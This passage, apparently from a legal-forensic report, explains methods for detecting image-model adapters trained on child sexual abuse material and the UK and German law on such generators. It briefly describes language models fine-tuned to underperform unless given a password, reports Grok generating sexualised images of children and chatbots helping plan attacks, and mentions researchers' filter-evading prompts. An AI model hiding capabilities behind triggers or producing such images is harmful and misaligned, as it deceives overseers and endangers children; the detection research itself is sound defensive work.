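| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | About 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The false positive rates in the paper's text and in one of its captions are consistent, although they seem to differ. The caption's figure of under 1 percent for ordinary adapters covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, while the text gives the higher rate for FLUX. For pornography adapters, the text's 1.90 percent rounds to 2 percent, the bottom of the caption's 2–4 percent range. The researchers used only four noise samples for FLUX instead of 512, because of the computation required and the security restrictions, which may have contributed to the errors on ordinary adapters.

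Classifiers trained on raw weights did much worse on CSAM, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. There were too few CSAM adapters for them to learn from such long lists of numbers.

Detecting every CSAM adapter is impressive, but the samples are small. A method that misses 15 percent of such adapters would still have about a one in 20 chance of detecting every one in a sample of 18. In a sample of 74, a method that misses 4 percent would have about the same chance. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the categories can be separated in the data they had, and do not claim near-perfect detection in ordinary use.

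The last column matters most for a man who says he trained his adapter on lawful adult pornography. A rate of 2–4 percent means the test would flag 20 to 40 of every 1,000 such adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged adapters may have learned from abuse images, since CivitAI's uploaders do not have to disclose their training data. Until someone shows this, an expert who quotes the false positive rate should count the flagged adapters as errors.

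Adapters trained on lawful photographs of children are another difficult comparison. The ordinary adapters were selected at random from CivitAI, and the published error rates do not separate out any that depict children. If few of them did, the error rate of under 1 percent is weak evidence about the risk to a parent who trains an adapter on family photographs.

The researchers also withheld where the CSAM adapters came from and how they were verified, to avoid helping offenders find the files. This was sensible, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether many of the adapters had the same maker or were trained on the same series of pictures. If so, the classifier may have learned to recognise that group and could miss CSAM adapters from elsewhere. The controlled study addressed this problem by holding out whole collections for testing, but the published CSAM results come from ordinary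 cross-validation, which trains and tests the classifier on different adapters from the same pool.

### The strongest direction of change

Africa and colleagues instead apply linear algebra to the adapter's matrices without running the model, so no compressed image is ever created. An ordinary computer can handle the calculations.

An adapter's update, BA, takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, which the software adds to the layer's output. To draw a particular subject, the update has to respond to some cue in its input and add something suitable to the output. In the simplest case, it does only this:

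BA = γ · w · aᵀ

For an input x, the update adds γ(a·x)w. The term a·x measures how strongly the cue is present, w is the vector added in response, and γ sets the overall strength. The method tries to recover the direction of w because that direction reflects what the adapter has learned to draw.

Take w = (3, 4), a = (1, 2) and γ = 1. The matrix BA then has the rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). The input (1, 0) gives (3, 4), the input (0, 1) gives (6, 8), and every other input also gives a multiple of (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.6, 0.8), which is called the leading left singular vector, or u₁.

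A real update does several things at once. Suppose the adapter has also learned something weaker, so that

B has the rows (3, −0.4) and (4, 0.3)

A has the rows (1, 2) and (2, −1)

BA has the rows (2.2, 6.4) and (4.6, 7.7)

The direction (3, 4) is no longer obvious from the numbers in BA. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, separates the matrix into component directions and gives the strength of each. Here it finds (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of about 11.2 and (−0.8, 0.6) with a strength of about 1.1. Africa and colleagues keep only the stronger direction. Doubling every number in BA would double both strengths but leave the directions the same, so the overall size of the changes does not affect the classifier's result.

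For each Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter, they calculate u₁ for 16 matrices in the layers where the prompt influences the image and join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. They then train a simple classifier on the lists from adapters whose subjects are known.

Their main test used 957 adapters in seven categories: human faces, birds, scenes, objects, textures, satellite images of land, and a mixture of animal and plant genera. The average AUROC for distinguishing one category from the rest was 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Other classifiers could not predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimiser from u₁, which is good evidence that the main classifier did not rely on training settings.

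When the classifier had to name a single category for each adapter, it was right about 76 percent of the time, averaged over the categories, so the method is less decisive than its AUROC of 0.976 makes it look. The classifier tended to confuse similar subjects, such as birds with other wildlife.

The picture collections also explain part of its accuracy. Each category had its own source, so recognising the source was often enough to get the category right. Birds appeared in two independent collections, which allowed a fairer test. A classifier trained on bird adapters from both collections identified birds with an AUROC of 0.957. One trained on a single collection and tested on birds from the other scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the training collection. The method does recognise birds, but less well than the main result suggests.

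### Apparent age as a stand-in

Africa and colleagues had no CSAM adapters, so they used apparent age as a lawful substitute. They trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of adults, youths or children, and the method distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one collection, so differences between collections cannot explain this result.

The researchers then applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures. A useful classifier should be undecided about these, giving each of the three age groups a probability near one third. The probability of the most likely group averaged 0.367 and never exceeded 0.7, the researchers' threshold for a confident answer. If other unrelated adapters resemble these, the true rate of confident errors is probably below 0.5 percent.

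The classifier was also undecided about 100 adapters trained on pictures of people without age labels. The researchers take this as a sign that it responds to age and not just to faces. But people in photographs have apparent ages, so a classifier that could recognise age in any adapter might be expected to identify many of these as adult. It may instead recognise age only in adapters trained on the same collection of generated faces, in which case it could also be undecided about an adapter trained on photographs of a real child.

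In another experiment, 270 adapters were trained on mixtures of adult and child faces, with between 10 and 90 percent children. The classifier had not been trained on mixtures, but the probability it gave for "child" rose steadily with the share of child pictures, passing 50 percent when that share was about 55 percent. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. Such an estimate could interest a court where the law covers only systems made "primarily" for abuse images. But these adapters varied only in the age of the faces, and nobody has tried the method on mixtures of abuse images and lawful pornography.

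All of these experiments used lawful pictures, and "child" in the results means an adapter trained on ordinary generated faces of children. If the classifier works as intended, it should therefore label the parent's birthday-book adapter as child-related, which would be correct but would not be evidence of a crime. Adding a second classifier for sexual content would not fully solve the problem, because an adapter might have learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful sexual pictures of adults without learning from any picture that combined the two. A closely related problem is showing that a model learned a particular person's likeness in combination with sexual imagery, which Mai and colleagues describe as unsolved.

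They also say that results from lawful substitutes may not carry over to real CSAM adapters, because a model might represent abuse images differently from either ingredient and offenders might train their adapters in ways that the substitutes do not imitate. Mai and colleagues propose that organisations authorised under the UK's technology testing defence repeat such experiments on real material, once ministers bring the defence into operation.

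### How the two methods compare

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on the same lawful adapters:

| Task | Gaussian probing, AUROC | Singular vectors, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Apparent age | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Animal and plant genera | 0.860 | 0.987 |

The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing because this version recorded only one layer, and Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several worked better.

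The methods tended to make different mistakes. Probing was better at birds, scenes and textures, and singular vectors were better at age, genera and objects. Combining them raised the AUROC for the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, and the share of adapters assigned to the right category to about 90 percent. An examiner therefore benefits from using both, but agreement between them isn't independent confirmation, because both classifiers learned from the same reference adapters and any fault in that collection would affect both.

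Each method needs a separate classifier for every base model, because networks of different designs have different layers. Africa and colleagues obtained similar results on SDXL and on a version of FLUX, but only after training new reference adapters for each. An examiner has to identify the base model first, and may find that no classifier exists for it. Both studies examined only adapters, so an examiner applying either method to a full fine-tune or a merged checkpoint would have no published error rate to rely on.

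### Comparing noise estimates with the base model

Yuan and colleagues designed Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA) to determine whether an adapter has learned one particular person or character, which a classifier for a broad category cannot do. The method needs about ten pictures of the subject but no reference collection of adapters.

The examiner adds noise to one of these pictures, z, and has both the base model and the adapted model estimate the noise, as in a membership test. The score is the difference between their squared errors:

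score = ‖ε_adapted(z, t) − ε‖² − ‖ε_base(z, t) − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise that the examiner added, and t is the denoising step. Suppose that on pictures of herons the base model's error is 0.20 and the adapted model's is 0.14. The score is −0.06, so the adapter has made the model better at denoising pictures of herons. This could be a general improvement, so the examiner also calculates scores for 100 or more pictures of other subjects and uses software to check whether the heron scores stand out.

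The examiner may not know which prompts the adapter's maker used, which complicates the analysis. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt has less influence late in the denoising process, when the picture is already fairly clear. They use the adapted model unchanged for these late steps, but for the earlier, noisier steps they switch off the adapter's changes in the layers that process the prompt. Prompts written by captioning software then worked almost as well as the originals.

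The researchers tested PAIA on 320 fine-tunes they had made and 690 adapters from CivitAI. The models' subjects were celebrities and characters from cartoons, films and video games.

| Test | Accuracy | False positive rate implied by the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Their own celebrity fine-tunes | 92% | About 10% |
| CivitAI, celebrities | 94.0% | About 5% |
| CivitAI, cartoons | 96.9% | About 3% |
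| CivitAI, video games | 95.8% | About 6% |
| CivitAI, films | 92.7% | About 8% |

The researchers tested their own fine-tunes with pictures that were not used in training. A positive result therefore suggests that the adapter has learned the subject, but is not evidence that the maker used a particular photograph. On the same celebrity fine-tunes, the best method based on generating and checking images was 75 percent accurate.

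Many of the errors on the CivitAI adapters involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from the same film. This is a serious weakness for CSAM cases, where an examiner has to distinguish abuse images from similar adult pornography. Yuan and colleagues did not test any such comparison.

To look for CSAM directly, an examiner would need abuse images as the reference pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues rule the method out because private researchers and hosting companies cannot lawfully hold such images. Police can hold them, so the obstacle is smaller for them. If police suspect that an adapter reproduces a known victim, they could also use ordinary photographs of the child. A positive result would show that the adapter had learned the child's likeness, but an adapter made by the child's parent would give the same result.

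### A layered proposal from Bristol

In 2025 and 2026, several groups looked for ways to combine such methods. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) considers how to tell whether somebody has fine-tuned a diffusion model on illegal images. CameraForensics, a Bristol company, put the problem to a study group of mathematicians.

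Budd and colleagues propose four layers of analysis. One examines embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words and images. Another classifies trajectories, the paths the model follows as it removes noise. The other two inspect the model's parameters (its weights) and encode them with a neural network. Results from Africa and colleagues suggest that a combination could work better than any single method. But Budd and colleagues leave controlled experiments to future work, so their proposal has no error rates and cannot yet support an expert's opinion about a seized file.

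The company's brief, *ESGI Proposal*, required a method that works without information about how the model was trained, the settings for running it or the words that trigger it. This would make a successful method especially useful to police. The brief also restricted experiments to harmless subjects such as food, vehicles and landscapes, and warned against confusing a model's capability with intent.

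### Traces of fine-tuning in language models

Software can translate some of a language model's internal activity into words, which it cannot do for image models. An examiner may therefore get a description of what a language model was trained on without first guessing the category.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this by comparing fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They gave both versions the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations of a middle layer on the first five tokens. Subtracting one set from the other and averaging gives

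δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

where h is the list of activations at one token position. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The difference still contained traces of it, much as an adapter affects a diffusion model's response to pure noise.

They read the difference in two ways. The first converts δ into the words most closely associated with it. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". The second adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an ordinary request, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed. When a model trained on risky financial advice was asked in this way for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it produced text about high-growth stocks and doubling one's money.

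To measure how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to an AI agent and had it work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad subject or aim in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an agent that had 50 prompts but no clues. The agent with the clues gave a largely complete description for 30 percent of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1 percent. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty to all four figures.

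The method also seems to tolerate some uncertainty about which model was the parent. In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with an earlier ancestor, from before the developer had trained it to chat. The agent did about as well, although the difference between the models now included the effects of the chat training.

However, the 33 models were unusually easy cases, because each was trained on data with a single theme. Minder and colleagues think the models had overfitted, meaning they had absorbed the theme so strongly that it affected their response to everything. Models trained more broadly, as chatbots are, showed little or no trace of their training, and models adapted to a professional field fell in between. Finding nothing with this method is therefore weak evidence that nobody specialised the model.

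Africa and colleagues also cite *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, an October 2025 study by Goel, Kim and colleagues, as evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces inside a model.

A newer technique trains a model to describe its own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) starts with a set of adapters for one language model, each of which gives it a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the user supplies a password. The researchers then train one further adapter, the introspection adapter, on all these altered models together to make each of them describe its own behaviour accurately. To test it, they load it on altered models not used in its training, and another language model scores the descriptions from 1 to 10.

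A chatbot's ordinary account of itself is unreliable. An introspection adapter doesn't guarantee a true account either, but it is an improvement because researchers can measure how often its descriptions are wrong, using models whose training they know. In an investigation, the description would be most useful as a lead. If it mentioned writing fraudulent emails, for example, the examiner could test whether the model does this and search the suspect's files for matching training data.

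These techniques are hard to apply to suspected CSAM models. Exaggerating the effect of fine-tuning in an image model would mean generating the images the examiner is trying to avoid. *Position* (2026), a paper on child safety in AI, describes interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, as an unexplored way to audit models for CSAM capability. One reason is that researchers may put themselves at risk by looking for models trained on CSAM.

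### From resemblance to specialisation and purpose

A positive result from Gaussian probing or the singular-vector method means that the suspect adapter resembles the reference adapters in one category more than those in the other categories. This is evidence of specialisation and, indirectly, of the kind of data the adapter was trained on. The strength of the evidence depends on which alternatives the reference collection included. For example, a classifier with only three categories has to put an adapter for medical illustrations in one of them, even if the collection contains nothing like it.

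The result cannot show how much the adapter adds to what the base model could already do. Mai and colleagues call this addition uplift, and cite a proposal that legal liability for a fine-tune should depend on whether it introduces a harmful capability that the base model lacks. An adapter trained for a single step on abuse images might resemble the CSAM reference adapters yet add almost nothing. An expert who has used only non-generative methods should not tell a court how well the adapter works.

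Testing each file on a computer separately can miss a harmful combination. Mai and colleagues describe a case in which investigators seize several models and tools that can produce CSAM together, although none is clearly a CSAM generator on its own. The researchers found no established way to measure how much each component contributes. Saved configurations and prompts may be better evidence of which components the suspect combined.

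The two methods are weaker still as evidence of purpose. Even if both correctly flag an adapter as specialised for CSAM, its weights could be much the same whether the maker chose the training pictures one by one or never looked at them. Mai and colleagues leave open how much specialisation is needed to establish intent, and they know of no prosecutions under the new generator laws that could help answer the question.

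A test that doesn't generate images can help police decide which of several hundred unlabelled adapters to investigate first, and it spares them from viewing abusive images to make that choice. They can then look for the training folder, captions and messages connected with the flagged file, which are more likely to show why somebody made it.

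## General-purpose models and wrongful accusation

An ordinary image model can produce abuse images even if nobody tuned it to do so. When police find such an image, or a test flags a file, they may therefore suspect someone who built or used a model for lawful reasons.

### How an untuned model produces forbidden images

A model that has learned to draw teapots and glass objects can usually draw a glass teapot, even if its training data contained none. In the same way, a model can produce abuse images after learning from separate pictures of children and adult pornography. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, report that child-protection groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged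 to follow the groups' recommendations.

Creţu and colleagues, who include Elissa Redmiles, tested how much protection this gives. Even the best of more than 20 automatic detectors missed enough pictures of children to leave millions in a dataset of billions. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered data and tried to make them produce a child wearing glasses, as in the preliminary results that Redmiles described. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

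1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 22 percent of attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 12. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to succeed with high probability, though the children they drew looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning on pictures of children could restore the concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues also cite a model whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data. The developers could not get it to draw a person, but it was far less versatile than any commercial model.

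The formula also shows that a single picture proves little about a model. If a model produces an abuse image once in 1,000 attempts, a user who makes 3,000 pictures has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one.

Some base models may also have learned from real abuse images. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion web links to captioned pictures. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries were suspected CSAM, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION took the list offline. In August 2024 it released a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, but this did not change models that developers had already trained.

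Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's online safety, cited the Stanford finding in the House of Lords. The finding is good evidence of careless data collection but poor evidence of purpose, because the suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the list and its compilers had gathered links automatically.

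A user can also get a forbidden picture without asking for one. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) gave six well-known image models prompts that specified adults. They generated 400,000 erotic images, according to ATHENE (2026), the German cybersecurity research centre where they work. All six models produced some figures that age-estimation software classified as minors, and the share reached 36 percent in the worst case. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image had the highest shares.

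The software's errors make these figures less reliable, because it may mistake a young-looking adult for a 17-year-old. The study still gives some support to people who claim, as the accused man in Utah did, that images of children appeared by accident, provided their saved prompts asked for adults.

### Who could be wrongly implicated

A technical finding can be correct and still implicate an innocent person or company. Developers of base models face the greatest risk of wrongful accusation because so many other models are derived from theirs. A lineage test may trace an abuse adapter to a company's model, or an abuse image may carry the company's mark. Testing the base model without the adapter can help clear the company if the base model shows no comparable tendency to produce such images. Records showing that the company collected its data in bulk for general use and tried to remove illegal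 pictures can also help.

German law is less favourable to developers. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) analysed when a person responsible for a model could be guilty of aiding a user who generates CSAM with it. They conclude that if a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, but the original developer may still face charges.

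**Makers of lawful adult fine-tunes** are at greater risk of being wrongly implicated by the tests themselves. A weight classifier may flag their adapters as CSAM, and a membership test may respond to poses and lighting that lawful pornography shares with abuse images. Their adapters may also produce some figures who look under 18, as the unmodified models did in Göller and Steinebach's study. The training folder is the best defense against all three findings, especially if the pictures come from commercial producers, whom US law requires to keep records of performers' ages. An expert can check whether the folder is complete by retraining the adapter from it.

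Creţu and colleagues' results also point to a risk for parents. Suppose a developer removes every child from its training data, and a father then fine-tunes the model on family photographs. If the base model can already produce pornography, his adapter adds the missing ability to depict children, so he could be liable under the proposal to judge a fine-tune by its uplift. The photographs, his prompts and the birthday book he made with them would show that he had an innocent reason for training the adapter.

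Researchers and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) may have the most incriminating computers. An examiner might find prompts designed to get past a filter, a model specialised for abuse images and perhaps some of the images themselves, all of which could also be found on an offender's computer. Documents written before the work began, such as a test plan, an employer's instructions or an official authorisation, distinguish the researcher from the offender. It also helps if the researcher stored the results securely and reported them to the developer. These records can show that the purpose was research, but whether the work was lawful depends on the defences available in that country.

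Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that German courts should judge a downloadable model's safeguards by the standards at the time of download. That creates a problem for researchers who publish models, because many universities deposit them in permanent archives, where nobody can update them. A model with good safeguards in 2024 might look recklessly unprotected to someone who downloads it years later. The archive's dated record would, however, show what the researcher knew and did at the time of publication.

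Hosting sites can come under suspicion because a generator is on their servers and their logs record thousands of downloads. A host is most likely to be cleared if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. German law protects hosts much as section 46A does, but courts have not always limited liability in this way. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year prison sentence because customers of the internet provider had accessed CSAM. A higher court overturned the ruling the following year. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that German providers lacked legal certainty until a new law in 2007.

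People who download or merge files may possess an unlawful component without knowing it, like the woman who built her heron model on a popular checkpoint. The incriminating finding would be a CSAM adapter somewhere in the file's ancestry. If the hash of her download matches a file that a public site offered under an innocent description, she received the same file as the site's other users. Someone who merges files benefits from keeping the recipe, which lists the components and their proportions. A recipe that names five landscape adapters from a public site, one of them falsely labelled, is good evidence that the person who merged them was deceived.

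None of these records is conclusive. An offender can describe himself as a researcher, and a host can delay opening its complaints.

### Should the law cover general-purpose models?

Banning only purpose-built models protects most of these people but leaves general-purpose models largely to regulators. Several peers thought this was a serious gap. In March 2026 Kidron proposed Amendment 209 to the Crime and Policing Bill. UK Parliament published the amendment with an explanatory note that general-purpose models could still be used to create CSA images.

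The amendment would have required every provider of an online service, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use it to create such images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or, if the Online Safety Act did not cover the provider, to the National Crime Agency. It would then have had 14 days to agree on measures to reduce the risk. The agency could have fined providers outside the Act up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

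Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary debates, has the full arguments. Lord Clement-Jones wanted providers to check their models before release, because enforcement afterwards comes too late for the children concerned. Lord Russell called purpose-built models "the tip of the iceberg". Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents sue for damages. Kidron said that the government had adopted an earlier amendment of hers but narrowed it to files made "deliberately and exclusively" for child sexual abuse, and that Amendment 209 would have been unnecessary without that change. Her description makes the offence sound narrower than it is, since section 46A does not contain the word "exclusively".

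Lord Hanson replied for the government that ministers would gain the power to bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act, and that the technology testing defence would let companies check their models lawfully. He argued that Kidron's amendment would duplicate existing rules, create legal uncertainty and divert police from catching offenders. Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, supported the amendment's aim but asked who would decide whether a company's self-assessment was good enough.

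The Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121. The government's claim of duplication was weak at the time. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, images that a chatbot made without searching the internet generally fell outside the Online Safety Act unless they were pornographic. Lord Davies's question was harder to answer, because a company that chooses its own prompts can easily find nothing.

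The amendment would not have changed the meaning of section 46A. A company with a model capable of producing CSAM could have complied with the law by assessing the model honestly and reducing the risk. Capability is a reasonable basis for such a duty because a company can measure it and act on it, but it would be a poor definition of a serious crime because almost any model that can produce realistic images of people might meet that definition.

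### The proposal on unsafe chatbots

Two weeks later, the Lords supported a proposal that came much closer to making output a crime. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that on 18 March peers approved amendments that would make it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. This included material promoting terrorism or violence and, for children, also pornography and encouragement of suicide or self-harm.

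One of these amendments, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), made it an offence to supply a chatbot "which produces" the specified content. It set no minimum frequency and did not require the supplier to have wanted the result. Separate offences covered suppliers who failed to assess the risk or failed to reduce a risk they had found. Kidron cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan an attack. Those tests strengthen the case for regulation, but they also suggest that the offence, read literally, could have covered most chatbots on the market.

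Under such a law, an examiner would not have to establish the model's lineage, training data or purpose. A prosecutor could rely on a saved conversation, and the main dispute would be about how the user obtained it. The offences of failing to assess or reduce a risk would be fairer to suppliers, because they depend on what the supplier did.

The government preferred regulation, and on the same day the Lords also voted 83 to 64 for its new power to amend the Online Safety Act, according to UK Parliament. In April the House of Commons rejected the proposal to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the offences. In the debate of 16 April, republished by Parallel Parliament, she dismissed the government's alternative, which included a progress report by the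 end of the year, as "process not action". The final Act lets ministers extend regulation to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content.

### Grok and the evidence of product design

The debates took place soon after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. Kidron told the Lords that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate had counted at least 23,000 images featuring children. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and within three days X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images.

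No court has found that anyone built Grok to produce CSAM, but the controversy raises the question of whether a company's product decisions can be evidence of purpose.

Two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If they prove this, the feature will be good evidence that the company wanted Grok to make sexual images, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted images of children, since many adults want lawful pornography. A prosecutor under section 46A would need something more specific, such as advertising aimed at people with a sexual interest in children, or internal messages that treated them as customers.

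A marketed feature could matter more under section 99, the UK offence on nudification tools, because the test is what a reasonable person would think the tool is for. Burton notes in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that the planned ban raised questions about whether it would cover multi-purpose systems like Grok. A prosecutor could argue that an undressing feature is itself a "thing", even if the chatbot around it has many other uses. But section 99 came into force five months after the scandal, so it could apply only to what a company did from then on.

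AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general also allege the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. The lawsuits accuse the companies of harming consumers, which the attorneys general can try to prove without showing that anyone made Grok for CSAM. Weak safeguards can result from haste, cost, incompetence or a wish to attract users by imposing fewer restrictions, among other things. Creţu and colleagues found that even determined filtering of training data gives limited protection and makes a model worse at drawing related subjects, so the lack of such a filter is weak evidence of what a developer wanted.

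The history of a safeguard is more informative than its absence. If engineers had a working filter and managers ordered it switched off after seeing what it blocked, that would be strong evidence that the managers accepted that the model would produce such material. Kidron said that someone had reported a risk related to Grok as early as July 2025. An investigator would want to know who at the company read that report and what they did about it. X's quick changes in January suggest that some restrictions were feasible, but they don't explain why the company hadn't introduced them earlier.

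A proposed class action alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abuse images and reuses them to train it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Training records could test this claim. If they showed that staff had selected such images for training, that would be far stronger evidence of purpose than a missing filter. The case would look more like the careless collection behind LAION-5B if software had automatically reused all of Grok's output.

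xAI, for its part, sued a South Carolina man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as the first such case and notes that xAI was itself facing suits that argued the opposite. Both could be responsible. A user who asks for an abuse image commits his own wrong, but this doesn't establish that the company took reasonable care.

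### When accepting a risk counts as intent

German law could apply to a careless provider more easily than section 46A, because helping someone else's crime requires a weaker form of intent. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, who include prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office, explain that it can be enough for the provider to foresee that a user will generate CSAM and accept the risk, even without wanting it to happen. Only individuals can be guilty, so the accused would usually be the company's legal representative.

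On this view, product design can be direct evidence of intent. A provider with state-of-the-art moderation is unlikely to be guilty of aiding the user, because criminal law tolerates the remaining risk. Missing or outdated moderation may indicate that the provider consciously accepted the risk. A stated purpose that includes nudity can support that inference, and a stated purpose of producing CSAM makes the intent clear.

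They are less convincing on terms of use. They argue that a clause forbidding CSAM does not protect a provider and may even be used to prove that the provider foresaw the risk. The clause may well show foresight, but it does little to distinguish careful providers from careless ones, since both use such clauses. If courts gave it much weight, they would also discourage providers from warning their users. What the provider did to enforce the clause would be better evidence.

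The paper interprets existing law and says there is no known pending criminal case against a provider. It acknowledges that other experts may disagree. A British prosecutor could not simply apply its reasoning to section 46A, because accepting that some users will misuse a model is different from making the model for that use.

### "It produces forbidden output, therefore it was made for it"

Suppose police find an adapter and a folder of abuse images on a man's laptop, and a prosecutor argues that the images reveal what the adapter was for. The argument depends on several unstated premises:

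1. **The adapter was involved in making the images.** He may have made them with other software or downloaded them. Prompts and settings saved inside the pictures can often settle this.
2. **It produces such images readily.** He may have saved a few successes from thousands of attempts.
3. **The base model would not have produced them as readily without the adapter.** Otherwise, the images reveal little about the adapter.
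4. **Somebody trained the adapter to have this effect.** It may be a side effect of lawful training, as when the adapter for Japanese prints learned to draw herons.
5. **That person wanted it for creating abuse images.** A police laboratory could train the same adapter to test a detector.

If one of the first four premises is false, the images may still be enough to convict him of making or possessing them, but they no longer show what the adapter was for. If all five are true, somebody made the adapter for the prohibited use. To convict him of making it, the prosecution must also prove that he was that person.

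If a controlled comparison like the heron test shows that the adapter causes the output, prosecutors can avoid much of this difficulty by arguing only that the output needs an explanation. The output then supports the case without having to prove purpose by itself.

### "It has lawful uses, therefore it was not"

A model made for an unlawful purpose nearly always has lawful uses too. An adapter trained on abuse images can probably still draw a lawful portrait, because the base model already could. Lawful uses don't rule out an unlawful purpose, since a crowbar made for burglary can also open crates. A defence based on lawful uses also seems to fail under section 46A, though it would do better under the Texas "sole intent" rule.

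Lawful uses are still relevant because they may explain the maker's choices. For a general-purpose base model, they explain almost everything, including the billions of varied training pictures, the public release and the millions of users. An adapter's maker has to explain only the change that the adapter makes to the base model. The combined model's ability to generate landscapes does not explain that change if the base model generates them just as well alone.

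An illustrator might train an adapter on clinical photographs for a textbook on children's skin diseases. Because the pictures show undressed children, a classifier might wrongly flag the adapter as CSAM. Her lawful use explains the choice of pictures, the medical captions and the emails from her publisher. If a man offers the same explanation but his folder contains no medical pictures and his captions describe sexual acts, a textbook does not explain his choice of pictures or his captions.

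## How much weight a court can give the findings

Suppose a weight classifier flags the medical illustrator's adapter as CSAM. A jury can't tell from the classifier's error rates alone how likely the flag is to be right, because that also depends on how rare unlawful adapters are among the files tested and on the other evidence about her.

### One test and 100,000 adapters

Imagine that a hosting site has 100,000 adapters for FLUX, of which 100 are unlawful. (Nobody knows the true proportion.) The site tests them all with Gaussian probing. When Suriyakumar and colleagues tried the method on FLUX, it detected every CSAM adapter and wrongly flagged 4.21 percent of ordinary ones. At those rates, the site would get these results:

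| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lawful | 4,206 | 95,694 | 99,900 |
| All | 4,306 | 95,694 | 100,000 |

Only 100 of the 4,306 flags (about 2.3 percent) are correct. There are 999 lawful adapters for every unlawful one, so even a small error rate produces thousands of false flags.

The likelihood ratio (LR) measures how much a flag is worth as evidence. It is the chance that the test flags an unlawful adapter, divided by the chance that it flags a lawful one:

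LR = 1 / 0.0421 ≈ 24

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this number. On the hosting site, the odds that an adapter is unlawful start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 24 to 999, which is the same 2.3 percent. If police instead find an adapter on a computer, next to messages that already make it as likely as not that the file is unlawful, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 24 to 1, or about 96 percent.

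| Chance that the adapter is unlawful, before the test | After a flag |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% |
| 1 in 2 | 96% |

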